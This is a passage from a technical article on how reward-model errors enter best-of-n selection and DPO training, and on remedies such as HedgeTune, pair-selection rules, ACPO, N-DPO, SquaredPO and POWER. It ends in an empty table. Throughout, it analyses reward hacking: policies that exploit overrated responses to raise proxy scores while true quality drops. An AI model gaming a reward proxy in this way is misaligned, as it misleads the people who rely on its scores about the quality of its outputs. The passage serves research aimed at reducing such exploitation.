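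∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically. For example, suppose q(u) = u − 0.8·u^40. Quality then rises with the proxy score up to about the 91st percentile, where it is 0.89, and drops to 0.2 at the very top. Average quality is 0.48 for a single random response and peaks at 0.76 when the proxy selects the best of n = 7 responses. At n = 100 it is 0.42, which is lower than for a single random response.

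Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer rule that picks among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 all responses are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected responses, because raising λ slightly still helps while the correlation is positive.

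One synthetic test used a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. The tuned soft rule improved expected true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second experiment used small proxy reward models trained on preferences from a larger gold reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in gold reward when the proxy led to exploitation, and the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy, when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start.

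HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. These can come from a strong language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. Best-of-n always draws from the same reference model, so one sample of scored responses covers every value of n. The measurement is harder to reuse for a fine-tuned policy, because fine-tuning changes which responses the policy produces, and a threshold measured on the reference model's responses may no longer hold for them.

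## Choosing training pairs by their place in the reward distribution

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so a shaping function has no score to act on. But the responses in those pairs are often selected using a reward model, and its errors reach the policy through that selection. Developers can limit the effect of these errors by controlling which parts of the reward distribution the chosen and rejected responses come from.

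The usual method is max-min selection. The model to be trained writes several responses to each prompt, commonly five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. This needs no human labels, and developers still use it. *MINT* (2026), a method for balancing two objectives, scores each response by the lower of its two rewards and then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

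### More samples, more extreme pairs

Drawing more samples looks like an easy way to get better pairs. Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of five responses then scores μ + 1.16σ on average, and the best of 200 scores μ + 2.75σ. The worst response moves down by the same amount. For large n the approximation is:

average of the highest score ≈ μ + σ · √(2 log n)

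The best of five sits at the 83rd percentile on average and the best of 200 at the 99.5th.

Choosing the response with the highest score favors responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. If score is quality plus an independent error, and both are normal with the same variance, then error accounts on average for half of the gap between a response's score and the mean. The highest-scoring of five responses is overrated by 0.58σ on average, and the highest-scoring of 200 by 1.37σ. Quality rises by the same amount in this case, so more samples still help, but they stop helping when the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. In the three-response example, max-min selection picks the overrated response C about 10% of the time with five samples and 98% of the time with 200, and the average true acceptability of the chosen response falls from 0.84 to 0.41.

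Real reward models make this kind of mistake too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n selection, includes a response that a learned reward model scored at the 99.8th percentile. The response was long and full of mathematical steps, but it ignored the required format and gave the wrong final answer.

The bottom tail has a different problem. The lowest-reward response out of 200 may break off halfway or drift into another language. The policy almost never does this, so using a training pair to discourage it is probably a waste.

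### Seven positions and 21 pairings

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested what happens to max-min selection as the number of samples grows. Their four starting models were the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they first fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and the instruction-tuned releases of the same families. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and scored the responses with ArmoRM, an open reward model. They trained each policy with DPO for one epoch and measured length-controlled win rates on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0.

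Increasing the samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve any of the four models. The base Llama's results went up and down, and the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly before declining. The instruction-tuned Llama did worst, with a win rate of 45.23% at 5 samples, 46.88% at 20, 42.98% at 60 and, in a later run, 42.01% at 400. Training loss fell as the number of samples increased, so the policies were fitting their pairs better without a steady improvement in results.

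To find out which end of the distribution was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and fitted a normal distribution to each prompt's scores. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. They built one training set from each pairing and trained all four models on each set, producing 84 policies.

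The best results came from pairing a chosen response whose reward was at the maximum or μ + 2σ with a rejected response at μ − 2σ. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 48.18% with μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ, about three points above the usual recipe with five samples. Pairs with similar rewards did badly. With μ + 2σ against μ + σ, the same model reached only 34.63%, though this was still well above its starting 23.75%. None of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

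A second round with 400 samples per prompt, on the instruction-tuned Llama only, shows the pattern more clearly. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: nearest μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Nearest μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Nearest μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Nearest μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
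| Nearest μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

Moving the rejected response from the minimum to μ − 2σ gained 7 points in one column and 11 in the other, a large effect for a small change. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of responses fall below μ − 2σ, so out of 400 the method rejects roughly the ninth or tenth worst response instead of the very worst. The exact position between μ − 2σ and μ hardly mattered. Differences of one or two points could be chance, given 805 test prompts and no reported repeats of the training runs.

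Xiao and colleagues explain the failure of max-min selection as overfitting. As n grows, the score gap between the two responses grows like 2σ√(2 log n), and they argue that this flattens the loss, −log σ(gap), and leaves little to learn. But they confuse the reward model's scores with the implicit rewards in the DPO loss. The implicit rewards start at zero whatever the scores were, so every pair begins with the same weight of ½ in the gradient, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains. A large score gap therefore doesn't flatten the loss by itself, though extreme pairs may well be easy to separate, which would fit the low training loss.

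The results in the table are also evidence against the gap as the explanation. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 is near μ + 3σ and the lowest near μ − 3σ. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ − 2σ then gives the same gap, about 5σ, as pairing one at μ + 2σ with the lowest, but the first pairing reached 49.09% and the second 39.35%. Something about the lowest-scoring responses made them bad training material, although nobody has reported reading them to find out what.

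In a follow-up experiment with 200 samples, Xiao and colleagues added positions at μ ± 3σ and μ ± 4σ and found that they performed like the minimum and maximum. This result is less informative than it looks, because a normal sample of 200 contains a response below μ − 3σ only about a quarter of the time. The response nearest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ would usually have been the minimum.

### A worked example with ten scores

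Fitting a distribution to each prompt needs a lot of samples. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a prompt and the reward model gives them these scores, in the order they were written:

5.4, 4.6, 6.2, 4.8, 5.6, 7.2, 5.1, 1.0, 5.9, 4.2

The mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1.56. Max-min selection pairs 7.2 with 1.0. The seven positions come out as follows.

| Position | Target score | Nearest response |
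|---|---|---|
| Minimum | – | 1.0 |
| μ − 2σ | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| μ − σ | 3.44 | 4.2 |
| μ | 5.00 | 5.1 |
| μ + σ | 6.56 | 6.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 8.13 | 7.2 |
| Maximum | – | 7.2 |

The rule meant to avoid the outlier selects it anyway, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. With ten or fewer scores, the lowest is always nearest to μ − 2σ, apart from ties, because two scores can't both be that far below the mean of such a small group.

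Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest a substitute that needs no fitting. The chosen response is the best of all n samples, and the rejected response is the worst of five picked at random. If the five are the first five in the list, the rejected response scores 4.6 and the chosen one 7.2. Five random samples out of ten still include the outlier half the time, but five out of 200 include the lowest response only 2.5% of the time.

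The worst of five is described as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but on average it scores μ − 1.16σ, which is much closer to μ − σ. The difference probably doesn't matter, because μ − σ and μ − 2σ performed about equally well.

With this rule, win rates rose on all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a small drop on the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, win rates rose similarly and then leveled off. Scores on four academic benchmarks with known answers didn't fall below the starting model's, so the gains didn't come with a loss of knowledge or arithmetic ability.

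Still, the extra samples help only a little. With 400 samples and the rejected response at μ − 2σ, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 49.1%. The developers of a rival method had already reported 48.2% for plain DPO with five samples on the same model, though Xiao and colleagues got only 45.2% in their own five-sample run. A developer who can generate only five samples loses a few points at most by staying with max-min selection.

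### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how good the policy becomes, and that the rejected responses usually matter much less.

Their main theorem describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Let chosen(y) be the probability that response y turns up as a chosen response to some prompt, and rejected(y) the probability that it turns up as a rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the best policy is:

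π(y) ∝ ref(y) · (chosen(y) / rejected(y))^(1/β)

This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with log(chosen(y) / rejected(y)) in place of the reward. It holds even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, a response three times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has its odds multiplied by 3^10, or about 59,000. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π(y) = chosen(y), so the policy can only be as good as its chosen examples.

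A further result concerns a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. The gradient on one pair is:

−β · w · (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

For small β, the weight w stays near ½. The average of ∇ log π(y) over a policy's own responses is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so the rejected term drops out on average. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty. Pan and colleagues checked this by training with DPO and with plain fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for plain fine-tuning.

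In their main experiments they started from an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model and paired each prompt with five responses of different quality, as ranked by a large Skywork reward model. They averaged each result over three runs. On UltraFeedback:

- With the worst response always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response went from the second-worst to the best.
- With the best response always chosen, the win rate moved only between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response went from the second-best to the worst.

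They also tested the quality of the chosen responses separately from the score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Raising the chosen responses' scores while holding the gap roughly constant gained 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses gained 0.8 to 1.4.

This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the choice of rejected response made a difference of 7 to 11 points. Pan and colleagues had only five responses per prompt, so their "worst" response is about as extreme as the worst-of-five that Xiao and colleagues recommend. Neither study found any harm in rejecting the worst of five. Xiao and colleagues found harm when they rejected the worst of several hundred, which Pan and colleagues didn't test. Both studies found that high-scoring chosen responses help and that the two responses mustn't be too close. Both also found that the exact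 choice of rejected response makes little difference as long as it is neither too close to the chosen one nor too extreme.

The theorem suggests why the extreme pairs fail. If every chosen response comes from the very top of the reward distribution and every rejected response from the very bottom, the ordinary responses in between almost never appear in the data. The numerator and denominator of the ratio are then both close to zero for most of what the policy writes, so the pairs don't determine how training treats those responses.

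Other researchers have disagreed about rejected responses for some time. Some want the strongest possible contrast and others want fine distinctions. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an ideal distribution for them, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model:

rejected(y) ∝ ref(y) · (ref(y) / target(y))^β

Here target(y) is the probability of y under the policy we want to end up with. At β = 0.1, a response that is ten times rarer under the target policy than under the reference model is only 1.26 times as common among the rejected responses as in the reference model's output, so the ideal rejected response is a nearly ordinary sample from the reference model. Nobody has the target policy in advance, and max-min selection breaks the assumption about chosen responses, so this result suggests which direction to adjust the selection but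 not exactly which responses to select.

### Whether to cap the chosen side

The evidence for taking the chosen response from a little below the top of the reward distribution is weak, though this would be the natural remedy if overrated responses at the top cause reward exploitation. In the 400-sample table, moving the chosen response from the maximum down to μ + 2σ raised the win rate by 1.6 points with the best rejected response and lowered it by 7.2 points with the worst-suited one. Xiao and colleagues found that, with the rejected response at μ − 2σ, win rates generally rose as the chosen response scored higher. Their results support a limit on the rejected response much more than a cap on the chosen one.

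They also don't show that max-min selection causes reward exploitation. That would require checking whether the trained policies' proxy rewards rose while quality didn't, but Xiao and colleagues report only win rates. Their plot, offered as evidence that the top responses keep improving with more samples, shows scores from the reward models themselves. The highest of 200 scores is bound to be at least as high as the highest of five, regardless of the responses' quality.

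The finding that no policy fell below its starting model is similarly limited to win rates on one benchmark. Pan and colleagues also trained on a smaller set of prompts, from Open Assistant 2, and measured both the AlpacaEval win rate and the score on IFEval, a test that checks by rule whether a response followed explicit instructions. Every pairing raised the win rate but lowered the IFEval score. The starting model scored 74.3 on IFEval, and the policy trained on second-worst against worst responses scored 66.5.

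A better reason to be cautious about choosing the top-scoring response is that these experiments used strong reward models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. With a weaker one, the highest-scoring of 200 responses could be much worse than it looks. A cap at μ + 2σ might not exclude it, though. In the three-response example, C has the highest score but is only 1.25σ above the mean, so it is also the response nearest to μ + 2σ. Choosing the response nearest to μ + σ would select A, the best one, but knowing that requires true quality measurements, which HedgeTune also needs to find its threshold.

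*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared several bounded rewards for inference-time alignment, where the reward steers a model's outputs without fine-tuning it. One was a simple ceiling, min(r, B), which reduced reward hacking but also gave the same reward to excellent and merely acceptable responses. In some cases, the results were worse than with no ceiling. A cap on chosen responses in DPO could lose information in the same way, because it discards the best candidates along with the overrated ones.

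### Filtering pairs by margin

Reward-margin filtering keeps the selection rule unchanged but discards pairs based on the gap between their scores. It usually removes pairs with small gaps. *MINT*, for instance, drops a conversation turn if the scores of its best and worst candidates differ by less than a set margin, which tends to happen with greetings and plain factual exchanges.

The reasoning is that pairs with small gaps have unreliable labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the higher-scoring response only 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, compared with 88% when it is 2. Small gaps are also common. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* that reward models' margins on human-labelled pairs cluster near zero, and that a notable number are negative, meaning the model disagrees with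 the human label.

A margin filter removes pairs whose two responses get similar scores from the reward model. It keeps pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin, and those pairs lead to exploitation. In the three-response example, a minimum gap of 0.1 would discard the pair of A and C, which the reward model ranks wrongly by 0.02. It would keep the pair of C and B, which has a gap of 0.16, even though that pair also pushes the policy towards C.

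Some filters remove large gaps too. *P²-DPO* (2026) computes how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one under the reference model, and keeps the central 95% of pairs. *ξ-DPO* (2026) keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to those that the policy already separates by more than a threshold ξ. The right threshold depends on the data. The threshold that left 99.9% of pairs below it was 0.45 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama 3, so a value tuned on one model can't simply be reused for another.

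The tests published in 2026 give margin filters mixed support. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that vision-language models trained on pairs with the largest margins did better overall than those trained on pairs with the smallest or random margins. As with max-min selection in general, pairs with larger margins tend to have better chosen responses, so the advantage may come from the effect that Pan and colleagues describe.

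Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found much smaller effects. They ran repeated rounds of DPO in which GPT-4o rated the policy's responses and one of its own, and they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by a minimum margin. Raising that minimum from 1 to 5 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points, and varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1. Leaving out GPT-4o's own responses lowered it by 6 to 10 points, which again suggests that good chosen responses matter more than the margin. These were single runs from 2024 with no unfiltered comparison, and GPT-4o also judged the win rates.

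Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest null result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared two ways of choosing pairs for online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. One method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The other picked pairs at random. Across several small models and judges, the first method did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

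Selecting pairs did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues also found clear signs of exploitation. With a weak reward model as the judge, policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model while their benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. This happened on most models whether the training pairs were selected or random. Both versions used the same judge to label the better response in each pair, so choosing the pairs more carefully couldn't correct its errors.

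## Keeping the implicit reward of chosen responses under control

Even with well-chosen pairs, DPO can make the chosen responses less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. With R(y) for the implicit reward of response y, the loss on a pair is:

loss = −log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) )

Training can lower the loss by making both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

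### Where the lost probability goes

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has three possible responses to a prompt. In the only training pair, the chosen response has a reference probability of 30% and the rejected response has 40%. The third response never appears in the data. The table compares two policies that training could produce and gives the loss for each at β = 1.

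| | Reference model | Both responses fall | Pair keeps its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30% | 20% | 46.7% |
| Rejected | 40% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Unseen | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

Both policies make the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. In the first, the log-probability of the chosen response drops from −1.20 to −1.61 and that of the rejected one from −0.92 to −2.30. The pair's total probability falls by 40 percentage points, all of which go to the unseen response, which may be excellent or terrible. PPO would sample that response more often as its probability rose, and the reward model would score it, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on it.

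*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how far this can go, assuming that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy can set every probability freely. The loss is then at its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has some probability, however small. A policy that minimizes the loss could therefore write almost entirely text from outside the training data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches the minimum, but not which policies minimize the loss.

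They also study a simple language model that draws each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat", "down" and "up", all equally likely at first, and the data contain "the cat sat down" as the chosen response and "the cat sat up" as the rejected one. The shared words cancel in the gradient, so training only raises the weight of "down" and lowers that of "up". The probability of the chosen response rises from 0.16% to about 0.22%, then falls to 0.06% by the time "down" is 7.4 times as likely as "the". At that point, the probability of "down down down down" is 24%.

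A real language model conditions on the preceding words, so it won't necessarily repeat a single word. But the example shows how training on a pair can favor text that exaggerates the difference between its two responses. Fisch and colleagues show that in this model the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect the similar pairs may leave the other pairs undertrained.

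### A finite target for the gap

Under the DPO loss a wider gap is always better. Fisch and colleagues replace this with a target. They first train an ordinary reward model r, then train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards matches the gap between the reward model's scores:

loss = ( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] )²

This method is called reward distillation. If the reward model's gap between the two responses is 1, a policy with an implicit gap of 1 has zero loss. Widening the implicit gap to 3 raises the loss to 4, whereas under DPO it would lower the loss. An older method, identity preference optimization (IPO), also uses a squared loss but sets the same target for every pair, while distillation sets a larger target when the reward model scores the responses further apart.

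The loss doesn't require a label for which response was chosen, so developers can use any pair of responses that the reward model can score. They can compute the scores before training, which keeps the procedure almost as simple as DPO.

Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response to every prompt, the policy with the lowest loss is the optimum of ordinary RLHF for that reward model. This coverage is necessary because distillation still constrains only the gap. With a target gap of 0.98, both policies in the table fit the single pair perfectly. Adding pairs that include the unseen response would rule out at least one of them. Real training data can't cover every response, so the result doesn't rule out displacement in practice.

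An extension of the method does constrain the level. Fisch and colleagues use several reward models and look for a policy that does well even under the least favorable of them. They show that this amounts to adding a penalty to the distillation loss:

loss = (smallest distillation loss over the reward models) + γ · KL(ref ‖ π)

This penalty swaps the two models in the usual KL penalty. It averages log(ref(y) / π(y)) over the reference model's responses, so it grows when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model would write. It is 0.42 for the table's first policy and 0.08 for the second. Among policies that make the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one, the penalty is lowest when the pair's total probability stays at its original 70%.

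The main experiment tested how a misleading length preference in the training data affects a small PaLM 2 model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues trained a gold reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The gold reward model tended to favor longer summaries, so the hardest sets were those in which shorter ones usually won.

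On the sets where the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, every version with distillation got a higher gold reward than DPO and IPO. The best of these used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length preference. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the reversed KL penalty did no better than the distillation methods, so the finite target seems to matter more than the penalty.

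The five reward models worked because the experimenters knew which spurious feature to vary. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. Without an artificial bias, the policy distilled from several reward models did only slightly better than DPO, winning 49.7% of comparisons and losing 46.9% on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

### Less pressure on the rejected response

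Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, treat the two sides of the pair differently. Their method, asymmetric constrained preference optimization, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor α:

loss = −log σ( R(chosen) − α · R(rejected) )

α = (R(chosen) − τ) / R(rejected), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The target τ is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two responses. Training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient, so α sets how strongly the update pushes on the rejected response relative to the chosen one.

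For two responses of 50 tokens each, the target is 10. If the implicit rewards are +4 and −3, the gap of 7 is below the target. The formula gives α = 2, which is capped at 1, so the loss is the same as DPO's. If the rewards are +4 and −12, the gap of 16 exceeds the target and α is 0.5. Once the chosen reward alone reaches 10, α is zero. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues kept α between 0.3 and 0.95, so some pressure on the rejected response always remained.

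This only changes the balance between the two pushes. In the second case, DPO's gradient would have a weight of about 0.0000001, because a gap of 16 leaves almost no loss. ACPO computes its loss from a gap of 10, which gives a weight of 0.000045, and applies half of that to the rejected response. ACPO therefore pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO would at that point, but it pushes the chosen one up harder still. The method does not guarantee that the chosen response will keep its probability.

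The experiments used InternVL3, a family of models that take images as well as text, and about 320,000 private preference pairs. At the end of training, the implicit rewards were approximately:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2 | −25 | 27 |
| ACPO | +10 | −20 | 30 |

The chosen reward in the DPO run was still positive, although Huang and colleagues present the run as a case of likelihood displacement. With their β of 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were on average far more likely than under the reference model. The reward rose early in training and declined after about 1,000 steps, so the displacement was a fall from a peak that never took the reward below its starting level.

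POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in the picture. The 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 with DPO and rose to 89.2 with ACPO. On a test of following instructions about images, the model scored 0.48 before training, 0.50 with DPO and 0.57 with ACPO. Setting α to 1 throughout lowered the POPE score to DPO's level. These results are decent evidence that the asymmetry helps on these tasks, though nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment with the same data.

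### Limiting what unseen responses can gain

Im and colleagues add a penalty for changing the pair's combined probability:

penalty = λ · ( log [ (π(chosen) + π(rejected)) / (ref(chosen) + ref(rejected)) ] )²

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.72 for the first policy in the opening table and zero for the second. The chosen response can still take probability from the rejected one, but the policy is penalized if the pair loses probability to unseen responses.

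This formula is unstable for long responses, because their probabilities are tiny and depend heavily on length. Im and colleagues' N-DPO therefore replaces each probability with its geometric mean per token, in both the penalty and the DPO loss. The change makes training practical but weakens the guarantee, since preserving the sum of two per-token averages doesn't preserve the pair's actual probability. Two responses of several hundred tokens also account for almost none of what a model might write. If the penalty protects against bad unseen responses, it must do so indirectly, by limiting how much training changes the model's choice of words.

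They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also averaged the change in score across seven knowledge and reasoning tests with known answers.

| Model | Win rate: start | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: N-DPO | Test scores: DPO | Test scores: N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
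| OLMo 7B | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

Im and colleagues claim in their abstract a relative gain of more than 20% in Llama's AlpacaEval score, but the win rates they report give a gain of about 15%. More interestingly, N-DPO avoided most of the test-score losses that came with DPO. Results were mixed when they added the penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The win rate fell slightly on Mistral and Llama. It rose from 5.2% to 8.7% on OLMo, but OLMo's average test score fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 under ordinary SimPO.

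A simpler remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. In the same experiments, this lowered Llama's win rate to 4.1%, far below its starting level, but gave Mistral the best test scores of any method. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, got much better results from the same combination, with win rates within about four points of DPO's in all four of their settings and slightly higher in one. Directly raising the probability of the chosen responses is therefore harmful in some set-ups but not in others.

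Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. One can write a whole family of penalties in terms of the ratio t = π(y) / ref(y):

penalty = sum over responses of ref(y) · f(t)

The KL divergence uses f(t) = t · log t. Other functions lead to a loss of the same form as DPO's, with β times the slope of f in place of the implicit reward:

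loss = −log σ( β · f′(t_chosen) − β · f′(t_rejected) )

Pipano and colleagues prove that this loss stays the same if the original penalty covers only responses in the training pairs. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't ensure that the policy stays close to the reference model on other responses.

The function t · log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so a KL penalty that covers only the training responses is smallest when each of them has fallen to about 37% of its reference probability. The full KL divergence has no such minimum, because it also counts the responses that gain the lost probability. Pipano and colleagues show that if some unseen response scores at least as high as every response in the data, the best policies under the restricted penalty cut every training response, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its reference probability.

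They conclude that f should have its minimum at t = 1 or above, and call such functions displacement-resistant. The slope of f must also go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, or the substitution that produces the loss fails. Their own choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which has its minimum at t = 1 and a slope of (log t) / t:

loss = −log σ( β · (log t_chosen) / t_chosen − β · (log t_rejected) / t_rejected )

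Halving the chosen response's probability now lowers its term by 1.39β, compared with 0.69β in DPO. Above t = 1, the term rises only until t reaches e (about 2.7) and then declines, so there is no incentive to raise the chosen response's probability much.

But lowering the implicit rewards of both responses can still reduce the loss if the rejected response's reward falls further. Pipano and colleagues prove only that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, and acknowledge that it may not be sufficient.

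Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries for four epochs, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model. The table also includes χPO, which combines KL with a stronger divergence.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The chosen responses lost probability under SquaredPO too, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

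SquaredPO avoided the collapse, but its policies were barely better than the starting model. One likely reason is that its loss gets close to zero after only a small change in the policy. The experiments used β = 0.01. If the chosen response's probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls to 1% of its reference value, a small change for a whole response, the SquaredPO loss drops to 0.01, while the DPO loss is still 0.67. Training may therefore have stopped early. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune the settings for SquaredPO, so it might do better with a different β.

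### Comparisons that mislead by chance

Supporting the chosen response only makes sense if it deserved to win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is worse by a full point still wins 27% of the time. For a response that appears in many comparisons, these upsets average out, but for one that appears once, the upset is all the data contain. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways in which this can damage a policy:

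- In Type I reward hacking, a poor response with little data wins by chance and the policy learns to favor it.
- In Type II reward hacking, a good response with little data loses by chance and the policy unlearns it, even if the starting model already favored it.

Two constructed examples each have three possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO each have at least about a 10% probability of producing a policy more than 0.15 worse than the best available one. This holds for any β in DPO and for any amount of data, as long as the poor response appears only once. In the Type II example, the starting policy is already the best one, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. This can happen even when DPO is combined with fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Keeping the divergence from the starting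 model small doesn't prevent either type of failure, because the divergence doesn't depend on how much data supports each response.

Their answer to Type I is to be pessimistic about rewards. Many reward functions fit the comparisons almost equally well, and they look for a policy that does well under the least favorable of these, relative to the chosen responses in the data. A response with one lucky win gets little credit, because a reward function that rates it poorly fits the data nearly as well. They call the method POWER. With ℓ(y) for the average log-probability per token and |y| for the length, its practical version is:

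loss = −log σ( β · [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected) + 1/|chosen| − 1/|rejected|] ) − η · β · ℓ(chosen)

The last term fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses. It weights each response by how often it wins, so one lucky win has little influence next to many ordinary ones. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER's shortfall from the best policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example if η is above a threshold of about 0.005 for 1,000 comparisons. In the Type II example it still fails, with a shortfall of more than 0.2.

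For Type II, they update the preference labels during training. Every label starts at 1, which represents full trust in the recorded preference. After each step, the label moves a fraction γ of the way towards the value at which the pair would stop affecting the policy. For a pair with a single comparison, that value is the policy's predicted probability that the recorded winner is better.

Suppose the starting policy gives the recorded winner only a 20% chance of being better, and γ is 0.1. If the policy hardly changes, the label falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten steps and to about 0.20 after fifty, when the pair has almost no further effect. A rare pair contributes little to each update, so its label falls close to the policy's starting estimate before the policy has changed much, while a frequent pair changes the policy before its label has fallen that far. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that,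 in a simplified setting, the policy's preferences stay near their starting values for rare pairs and converge to the frequencies in the data for frequent pairs.

It's less clear what "rare" means for real preference data. Fisch and colleagues point out that most pairs have one annotation or a few at most, so nearly every pair is rare in the theorem's sense. If dynamic labels separate reliable comparisons from accidental ones, they must rely on the model generalizing from similar pairs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

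The combined method still did well in four experiments with Llama 3 8B. Two used existing preference data, and two used response pairs that the starting model wrote and a reward model scored. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Prompts and source of the pairs | DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
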